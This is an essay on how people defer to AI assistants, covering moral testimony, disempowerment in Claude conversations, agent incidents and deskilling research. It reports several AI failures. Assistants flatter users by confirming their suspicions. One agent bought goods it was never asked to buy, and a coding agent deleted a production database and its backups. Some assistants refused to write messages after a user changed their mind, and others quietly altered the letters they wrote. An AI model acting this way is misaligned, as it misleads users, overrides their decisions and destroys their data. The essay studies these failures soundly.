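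One reply is that people often ought to take moral advice, and she agrees. People who take advice assess what they hear, and so use their own understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that testimony can give people moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential. An assistant that explains why it thinks the man was unfair to his brother, and answers his objections, could therefore improve his moral understanding.

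Other replies defend deference itself. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. She thinks he should believe the women he knows when they tell him that a man is sexist, even if he can't see why. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. As Hills reports her view, the usual examples bother us because the person may be ignorant of something basic, the question may be so controversial that nobody is a reliable guide, or the person may be trying to avoid responsibility. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony does not produce understanding but denies that people would do better to ignore a reliable source, since ignoring it doesn't produce understanding either.

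Hills concedes that a person who cannot stop at one glass of wine should not copy someone who can, and that a person with poor moral judgment may do better by following instructions. She concludes that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a competent adult who defers on a moral question is missing something important. In the case of an apology, he probably is. An apology normally conveys that the person sees what he did wrong. If the man apologises because an assistant told him to, and could not say what for, his letter implies an understanding he does not have. Robert Howell adds that a judgment taken from someone else may not connect with a person's feelings, so the man might know that he should make peace but not want to. Hills answers that the feelings may come later and that believing the right thing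 could be a first step.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, to find out how often people hand such judgments to an assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe the models of a year ago.

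They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions go against those values. By values they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. Anthropic illustrates the three kinds of distortion with someone who is deciding whether to leave a job:

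- **Reality distortion:** Claude gives her false ideas about which other jobs would suit her.
- **Value judgment distortion:** she begins to care about titles or pay at the expense of creative fulfilment, which matters more to her.
- **Action distortion:** she sends a cover letter that Claude wrote, although it leaves out what really motivates her.

AI models read the conversations instead of people to protect privacy. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The table briefly describes each level and shows roughly how often it occurred.

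| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected (1 in 60) | Claude validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgment | The user sometimes asks its opinion on values (1 in 70) | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to it (1 in 2,100) |
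| Action | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) | The user hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

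Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of those given by human readers. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" counts as agreeing with one of "moderate". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figures are better evidence of the general scale of the problem than of exact rates.

The risk varied widely by subject and was highest for relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (Anthropic's own chart shows about 9.5%). The rate was about 5% for society and culture and for health, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The letter writer is therefore at much higher risk of distortion than the programmer.

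### What people asked for

People mostly asked for the responses they got. Sharma and colleagues used a model to summarise groups of similar conversations, which let them see patterns without reading private messages. In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude agreed with what the user already suspected more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. Its agreement sometimes included words like "CONFIRMED". The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Many of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation.

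For value judgments, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and Claude gave verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". For actions, the most common pattern was a complete script for a personal message. In some romantic conversations, Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the time to send them, and users came back for the next instruction. Here the reliance usually stayed steady through the conversation.

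Four conditions made these patterns more likely. Sharma and colleagues call them amplifying factors:

- **Vulnerability**, such as a crisis or isolation, was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations.
- **Attachment**, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, was severe in about 1 in 1,200.
- **Reliance and dependency**, such as being unable to get through the day without it, was severe in about 1 in 2,500.
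- **Authority projection**, such as calling Claude "Master" and asking its permission, was severe in about 1 in 3,900.

Potential for distortion and signs of actual distortion were both more common when a factor was more severe. This doesn't show that the factors caused the distortion. The same model rated the factors and the distortion from the same transcript, so anything troubling in a conversation may have raised all of its ratings.

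### Regret and approval

About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and about 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or helped write. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

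People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. Sharma and colleagues found no cases in this sample of a user clearly adopting a value judgment that was not their own, but such a change would be hard to spot in a single conversation.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or made a judgment that was not theirs, but above average when a user had adopted a false belief.

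This supports the suspicion that people's approval while using an AI system is weak evidence of what they would endorse on reflection. The people with the most reason to object to what happened were sometimes the least able to see it. However, users who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Approval also matters because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They gave it answers to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common such replies were. Training on preferences would therefore not necessarily make the problem worse, but companies could not rely on it to fix the problem.

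Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models cannot fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. They may also have sent fewer complaints about simple mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger part of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

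### Potential and harm

Most of these figures measure the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what she did next. Sharma and colleagues compare this with seeing a doctor. A doctor controls which medicines a patient can get and much of what the patient understands about her illness, so the potential is always there. Whether the patient is harmed depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own interest.

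When someone has an assistant make a significant decision, two of the three scales mainly measure how much he handed over, not whether the result suited him. Someone who gets what he wanted can therefore receive the same rating as someone who will regret the result, so the rates of potential harm overstate the actual harm. The rates of visible harm probably understate it, because people seldom return to an assistant to say that its advice went badly, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

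Sharma and colleagues also hold that deference is not disempowering in itself. Children rightly defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority. Deskilling is not necessarily disempowering either. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still see the world accurately and act on her values. Losing a skill disempowers her only if she needs it to do those things.

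Both claims follow from defining disempowerment by what happens to a person, not by what she is able to do. This makes disempowerment easier to measure, but it leaves out some of what people can lose. If a man always defers to an assistant that shares his values, his beliefs, judgments and actions may all be sound. He would still lack the moral understanding that Hills describes, and he would be in trouble if the company changed the assistant. The definition also applies to individuals in particular situations, so it doesn't cover the worry that humanity as a whole could lose influence over its institutions.

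### Dependency among reported failures

Public records of AI incidents contain more serious harm than most conversations with AI do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could involve more than one. It found unhealthy dependency in 54 incidents, meaning people had come to depend on an AI system for emotional support, judgment or tasks they used to manage themselves.

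In 49 of the 54 cases, the system had little autonomy and the user took part in every exchange. Most of these cases involved emotional dependency. One involved a 14-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot, withdrew from his family and friends, and later died by suicide. His case shows that conversation alone can create a harmful dependency.

The other five involved systems that performed most of the task themselves. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had it on for 37 minutes of his last trip. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings, and he died when the car hit a tractor-trailer. He was supposed to supervise the system, but it had worked well so often that he had stopped. Anyone in the role of approver or observer faces this risk.

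These counts do not measure how common dependency is, because the databases contain only publicly reported incidents. A slow loss of confidence or skill is unlikely to reach the news.

Delegation failed more often in other ways. In 261 incidents, the system did more than the user had asked. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 60 incidents, people could see a failure but had no time to stop it, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous systems. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

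Wang and colleagues found that all 12 kinds of failure they examined occurred with both more and less autonomous systems. They conclude that giving an agent less autonomy changes how it fails but does not rule out failure. Asking for the user's approval helps only if the request comes before the step that matters and the user is still paying attention.

### Changing one's mind

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may also resist a new instruction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, October 2026) describes cases in which an assistant, without permission, lets its picture of a user override the user's current request.

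In an experiment by Yang, six models each spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The simulated executive then reversed course and asked for an email, such as one inviting Alex back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in 41 of 45 runs, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider, while GPT-5.5 always wrote it. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote every message.

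Of the 197 messages the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for. Most of DeepSeek V4-Pro's emails to Alex added an apology, self-blame or a more conciliatory tone.

Yang then tested what people do when this happens. In an invented scenario, 360 participants backed a startup, used an assistant to write a letter supporting it, and later decided to withdraw their money. They asked the assistant, whose replies were all written in advance, for a letter cancelling the investment.

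Of the 60 people whose assistant complied, 88% sent the cancellation. When the assistant questioned the decision or asked permission to give its view, only 47% to 61% sent a letter, but every letter sent matched their request. Another 60 people received a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't mark the change, and 45 of them (75%) sent it. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. As a group, the people who received the altered letter felt no more questioned or pressured than those whose assistant had complied.

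Many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling. Even with the compliant assistant, 43% later said they would prefer to suspend the investment, so some who sent the altered letter may have been content with it. Participants also had little at stake and could only ask for changes to the letter, not edit it themselves. But open resistance let people see that the assistant disagreed, while the altered letter let them complete the task without noticing that they had carried out a different decision.

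Sometimes users want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code for him because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and he was pleased. Unlike the executive, he had made a second-order decision by adopting a rule and asking the assistant to enforce it.

### Back to the letter

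The man with the estranged brother handed over several judgments at once: why they stopped speaking, who was at fault, whether to apologise, how to word the apology and whether to post it. An assistant can help with all of these, but not equally well.

When a man asks an AI system about a quarrel with his brother, the system has only his account. If it tells him that his brother is jealous or has stopped caring, it is guessing at the brother's thoughts. Other people's thoughts were the most common subject of reality distortion in the Claude conversations. He can ask how his brother might tell the story, but the answer will also be a guess.

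He would do better to treat the assistant's view of who was at fault as advice than to defer to it. Suppose the assistant suggests he was wrong to miss their father's funeral. If he can say in his own words why that hurt his brother, and can now see that missing the wedding was a similar failure, he has some of the understanding that an apology should express. If he has only the assistant's verdict, he isn't ready to write the letter, even if the assistant could write it well.

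Once a man trying to reconcile with his brother knows what he wants to say, he gives up much less by letting an AI assistant choose the words. If he is clumsy with words, the assistant may well make him less likely to send a tactless sentence that could end the attempt. But it might also add an apology he did not intend, or soften something he meant to say plainly. His brother may also mind that the words came from a machine, even if every sentence is right.

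A man might ask an AI system for a letter, change a few words and say that he will send it. No one could judge from the transcript whether he had delegated well. He might have kept the rest because it expressed what he meant, or because it read better than anything he could have written.

He could also start by writing two lines himself, saying that he has been thinking about his brother and would like to talk. This would take five minutes and commit him to very little. He would learn from the reply whether his brother wants to hear from him, which no assistant can tell him.

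## Which skills to keep and how to keep them

Nobody can practise everything, and people have always let skills go when a tool made them unnecessary. Few drivers today could start a car with a hand crank. A programmer who can't write software without AI may have lost something more important, depending on what he would have used the skill for and whether he could relearn it in time if he needed it.

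### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer needing it

Deskilling can mean either losing an ability or never acquiring it, and the two call for different evidence. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what people produce with AI from what they can do alone. If *K*₀ is a person's unaided ability before a period of using AI, and *K*₁ is their unaided ability afterwards, the change is

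Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀.

A person has lost a skill if Δ*K* is negative. Someone can also fail to acquire a skill even when Δ*K* is positive, which Ke and colleagues, writing about medical training in 2026, call "never-skilling". Suppose a student's unaided test score rises from 30 to 40 over a term with an AI tutor, but would have risen to 60 without it. Researchers need a comparison group to detect this 20-point shortfall, because the student has improved and has no reason to complain.

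A skill becomes obsolete when people no longer have a use for it, whether or not anyone still has it. Obsolescence often leads to deskilling, because people stop practising what they don't need, but losing an obsolete skill does no harm. However, a skill can look obsolete for years and then be needed in an emergency.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who supervise automatic systems in factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still leave the operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch get no practice at controlling the process, so their skills are rusty when something goes wrong and they have to take over, which is also when the work is hardest.

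Operators get less practice at taking over as automation becomes more reliable. An operator whose system fails once a week takes over about 50 times a year, while one whose system fails once every five years may have no experience of taking over when it does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

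Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automatic system are usually those who used to do the work by hand. They can step in because of skills they learned doing that work, which their successors will not have had the chance to learn. The same may be true of programming. Many of the people who now review AI-written code learned to program without AI, so their ability to find mistakes in it is weak evidence of how well the next generation will find them.

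### Ten minutes with an assistant

In Bainbridge's examples, skills fade over months or years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect after about ten minutes. They ran three trials with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States.

In the first, 354 people had 15 fraction problems to solve. About half, chosen at random, had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but their answers did not affect their pay and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

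The people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for the control group, and skipped 20% against 11%.

The trial's method of excluding participants was flawed. To leave out people who could not do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this filter by copying. The control group shrank from 163 to 120, while the AI group shrank only from 191 to 185. The remaining AI group may therefore have included people who could not do fractions and would have been dropped from the control group.

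For the second trial, with 667 people, the researchers moved the filter to the start. Everyone did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who got none right. This removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. People might also have been reacting to the change of screen, so the researchers gave the control group a sidebar with solutions these participants had already seen, and took it away at the same point. The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

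| Final problems, without AI | Solved by AI group | Solved by control group | Skipped by AI group | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second trial (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third trial (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With the flaw corrected, the gap in solving fractions fell from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24), so the second trial alone does not show that AI made people give up sooner. The third trial found a significant difference in both.

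At the end of the second trial, participants in the AI group said how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly took answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference between answer-takers and hint-takers may come from who they were, or from chance, rather than from how they used it. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Since neither of these groups had AI help, that difference must come from who these people were, or from chance.

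Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Once someone is used to getting an answer in seconds, the same problem without help feels slower and harder than before. And people who never work through a problem alone don't find out what they can do. The trials did not separate these explanations from a simpler one, that people have little motivation to keep working on fractions when they have just lost a convenient tool and will be paid the same either way.

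### A term of mathematics and an hour of programming

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a longer experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or computers. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had correct solutions and advice from teachers about common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers.

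During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the control group averaged 32 points out of 100. The GPT Base students scored 17% lower, a difference of between five and six points. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group, despite their much higher practice scores.

GPT Base also gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it, so it might have taught students bad methods. But its mistakes on practice problems did little to explain how students did on the matching exam problems. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly used GPT Base as a crutch. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would make copying even more attractive.

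The students who had used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

Adults with years of experience can also fail to learn something new when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

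The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. This complicates the hope that programmers can let AI write code and keep the job of checking it, because people in this experiment learned to check code by writing it themselves.

The researchers used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns. Four people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, took the longest, 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They scored 65% in 22 minutes. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. These scores are only suggestive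 because the groups were small and people chose their own pattern.

While preparing the experiment, Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to get people to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use it used it anyway. In the next pilot, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

These experiments are about learning. The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

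*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws on records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after.

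The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could have affected the result a good deal. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

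A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
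|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, also worked on this trial. The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to recognise an adenoma but may have looked less carefully because they were used to the AI's help. That is bad for patients on the days without AI, but it is easier to correct than a lost skill.

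The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence than it seems. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase. All the doctors were also gaining experience over the roughly two years the phases took, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of long-term skill loss among accountants who had used an automatic accounting system for more than a decade. When their firm took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but the accountants were otherwise in the position Bainbridge described.

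### Workers who learned from the AI

Using AI can sometimes leave people more able. In a study of 5,172 customer-service agents, a company gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies while they chatted with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained the most. When the assistant broke down for a few minutes or hours, agents who had used it for only a month roughly returned to their old speed, but those who had used it for three months stayed faster than they had been before they got it. This suggests that the longer-term users had learned from the assistant rather than just relying on it.

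The breakdowns were rare and did not happen at random, so the estimates are rough. The researchers could measure how long each chat took during a breakdown, but not how well it went. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that following an AI's suggestions always prevents learning. The agents who followed the most suggestions at the start stayed faster during breakdowns, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement.

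Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, proposes that AI's effect on skill depends on what people do with its advice. A customer support agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and then handles the next customer, while a student who copies the solution to a problem gets no such feedback. The agents used fewer than four in ten suggestions on average, so they also had to judge each one. Tsipursky acknowledges that no study has tested this explanation directly. It may also matter that the agents were learning how the best agents worked and could soon use those methods again.

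Fan describes other trials in which AI helped. In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, those who had an AI assistant scored higher on a supervised test taken without it, and kept most of the gain a week later. The gains were mostly among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it write text for them lost theirs. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy and improved a great deal. They did all the responding themselves, and the AI judged their attempts.

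### What short trials leave open

If ten minutes with an AI lowers someone's score by six points, we can't multiply that to estimate the effect of a year's use. The effect might grow with use, level off, or vanish after a night's sleep. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. In a trial by Barcaui that Fan reports, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. That is a long follow-up for this research, but too short to show the effects over a career.

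The trials also control how people spend their time, so they don't show whether a student who finishes her homework in half the time would use the time she saves to learn something else. They don't show how fast people recover lost skills either. Someone who used to be good at a task can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, so a programmer who has forgotten how to code may need a few weeks, while someone who never learned may need years.

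Records of how millions of people use AI cover longer periods, but they mostly contain conversations rather than tests of what people can do alone. Fan found two exceptions, both on platforms with built-in assessment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper that the education policy organisation FutureEd reported on in 2026, used data from one of them, an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores then fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. This suggests that many students copied answers and learned less, although other things also changed in schools during those years.

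Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is reducing skills across the population, and proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to regular skill tests taken without AI. Until someone does this, people have to decide which skills to keep without knowing how fast they are losing them.

### Four reasons to keep a skill

**Checking the AI.** In its summary of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, Anthropic argues that people still need skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. This reason for keeping skills weakens as AI improves. In the earlier example, the woman caught half of the assistant's errors, and checking its answers raised her score only while it was less than about 96% accurate. If she loses practice by relying on the assistant and comes to catch only a fifth of its errors, checking helps only while it is less than about 90% accurate.

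Better AI can also take over some of the checking. Because of the risks of shared errors and manipulation, it still makes sense to keep some very good human checkers, who can find errors that a casual reviewer would miss, rather than ask everybody to be a mediocre checker.

**Coping without it.** This depends on how often the AI is unavailable and how bad that would be. If *p* is the number of times a year that a person has to do without it, *L*₀ the loss each time without the skill, *L*₁ the smaller loss with it, and *c* the yearly cost of staying in practice, then practising is worth it when

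*p*(*L*₀ − *L*₁) > *c*.

Suppose a programmer's AI assistant is down for two working days a year. If he has kept up his skills, he can do six hours of useful work on each of those days, and otherwise he can do nothing. Practising for two hours a month takes 24 hours a year and saves him 12, so he would do better to skip the practice and take the two days off. But if he looks after the software that a hospital uses to dispense medicines, and patients could be harmed while that software is down, the practice is worth the time.

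AI can become more capable without becoming more available, so progress does not directly weaken this reason to keep a skill. It may even strengthen it, since people rely more on a system that works well and then lose more when it stops. A good substitute does weaken it, such as a second system that doesn't fail at the same time as the first, or a colleague who has kept the skill. A firm with 20 programmers may only need three who can work without AI, as long as they are not all away at the same time.

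**Knowing what one wants.** People often find out what they want by trying to do something. A programmer building the first version of a tool may discover that it solves the wrong problem, and a man trying to write to his brother may realize he is angrier than he thought. If an AI assistant does the work so smoothly that they never struggle with it, they may accept an aim they would otherwise have revised.

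This is less true than people who love their craft tend to think. Someone who hires an architect can work out what house she wants from drawings without learning to draw, and an AI can produce 20 drawings for her in a minute. The reason is strongest for a few general abilities, such as putting a thought into words or noticing that an argument doesn't convince you, because people use these to judge everything else. AI will get better at guessing what people want as it improves. But a person with no view of her own can't tell a good guess from a persuasive one, so this reason weakens more slowly than the first. None of the experiments above measured it.

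Some people have reason to keep a skill because they value the activity itself. They like writing code or finding their way through an unfamiliar city, and would continue even if a machine did it perfectly. Better AI doesn't weaken this reason, or the related idea that achievement is part of a good life. But it only applies to people who value the activity. A programmer who enjoys coding has a good reason to keep doing it in his spare time, but that doesn't give his employer a reason to make a colleague do the same. The programmer may also find it harder to keep up his craft once hardly anyone around him practises it.

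### Navigating by the stars

Celestial navigation is a hard case because it seems like an obvious skill to let go. In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues used it as an example of a skill that people with GPS can lose without being disempowered. A navigator measures the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time, and works out a position from printed tables. With skill and a clear sky, the position is accurate to within a mile or two. A cheap GPS receiver is accurate to within a few metres and works under cloud.

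The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation to its officers in the 2000s but brought it back about a decade later. Satellite signals are weak, an enemy can jam or fake them, and a warship is most likely to lose them when it most needs to know where it is.

The second reason clearly applies to the navy, but much less to a weekend sailor. A spare receiver protects her if the first one breaks, and if GPS fails altogether she can usually follow the coast home. The first reason also has some force. A sextant is too inaccurate to correct a GPS position that is 50 metres out, but it would expose a fake one that is 20 miles out, because faking the signal doesn't change where the stars are. A much worse method can still be a useful check if it fails for different reasons. The third reason hardly applies, because measuring the height of a star rarely helps people learn where they want to go.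 The fourth is why some amateurs own sextants.

So most people can let celestial navigation go, while the navy should keep it for as long as it has no better backup. None of the four reasons covers whether there would be time to relearn the skill once somebody needed it. A retired officer with a textbook could teach a class in a few weeks, which is soon enough for a country that gradually loses confidence in its satellites. But a ship in the middle of an ocean needs someone on board who can already do it. A pilot whose instruments fail has only minutes, so he also needs to know already how to fly without them. A driver whose navigation device fails can stop and ask for directions, so she can forget almost everything about finding her way, as long as she can still read signs.

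If everyone gives up a skill, no one will be left to teach it. A society can preserve skills it might want back by keeping a few teachers and good records, which takes far less effort than keeping everyone in practice.

### Practising without the tool

Bainbridge's first suggestion was that operators should control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Aviation has done something similar. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand in normal service, for example when the workload is low, as well as in training. (Bastani and colleagues describe this advice as telling pilots to minimise their use of the autopilot, which is stronger than what it asked for.)

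Pilots lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

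This suggests that programmers may be more likely to lose their grasp of how the parts of a program fit together than their ability to type code from memory. They could keep some of that grasp by following what the assistant is doing and predicting its next step. The study is small, and the link with wandering minds does not show which caused which, but the result fits with the finding that some programmers learned most about Trio by questioning the code they had been given.

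The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that practice alone may not be enough to preserve a skill. After they began using AI, the doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, far more unaided practice than any airline or software company is likely to offer. If their detection rate really fell, lack of practice is very unlikely to have caused it. They may have needed to change how they worked without AI, for instance by deliberately looking for longer.

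### Trying first

People who attempt each task before asking for help get practice without setting time aside for it. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Harsh Kumar and colleagues found that AI explanations helped people learn to solve mathematics problems, and seemed to help most when people had tried the problem first. Psychologists call conditions that make practice harder but make its results last longer "desirable difficulties".

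Difficulty does not help a learner who makes no progress. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students in which some got feedback that only asked them to reflect on their work, and others got feedback that told them what to change. The first group was much less likely to revise anything, and a mixture of the two kinds worked best. A beginner might therefore try for ten minutes before asking for a hint, while an expert could reasonably try for longer. Trying first also takes time, so it only makes sense for skills that the person has decided to keep. Someone who only wants a program for his club's membership list has no reason to try writing it himself first.

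### Simulators and tests

Simulators allow people to practise emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to practise for real. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of working out what is wrong as well as the right response to each known fault. A programmer can easily get similar practice by having a colleague plant an error in a copy of the program and then trying to find it without AI. This exercises debugging, the skill in which the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind.

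People need regular tests because they are poor judges of which skills they have kept, as the Turkish students were. But results from ordinary work are often a bad test. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a doctor's detection rate has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, as the average did in Poland. To have an 80% chance of noticing, it would need about 820 unaided examinations from before and 820 from after. With only 100 of each, a doctor whose skill had not changed would still show a rise or fall of at least six points about a third of the time. In the Norwegian trial, six of the 13 doctors got worse and five got better, which is about what chance would produce. A better test would show every doctor the same recorded examinations, in which experts have already located the adenomas.

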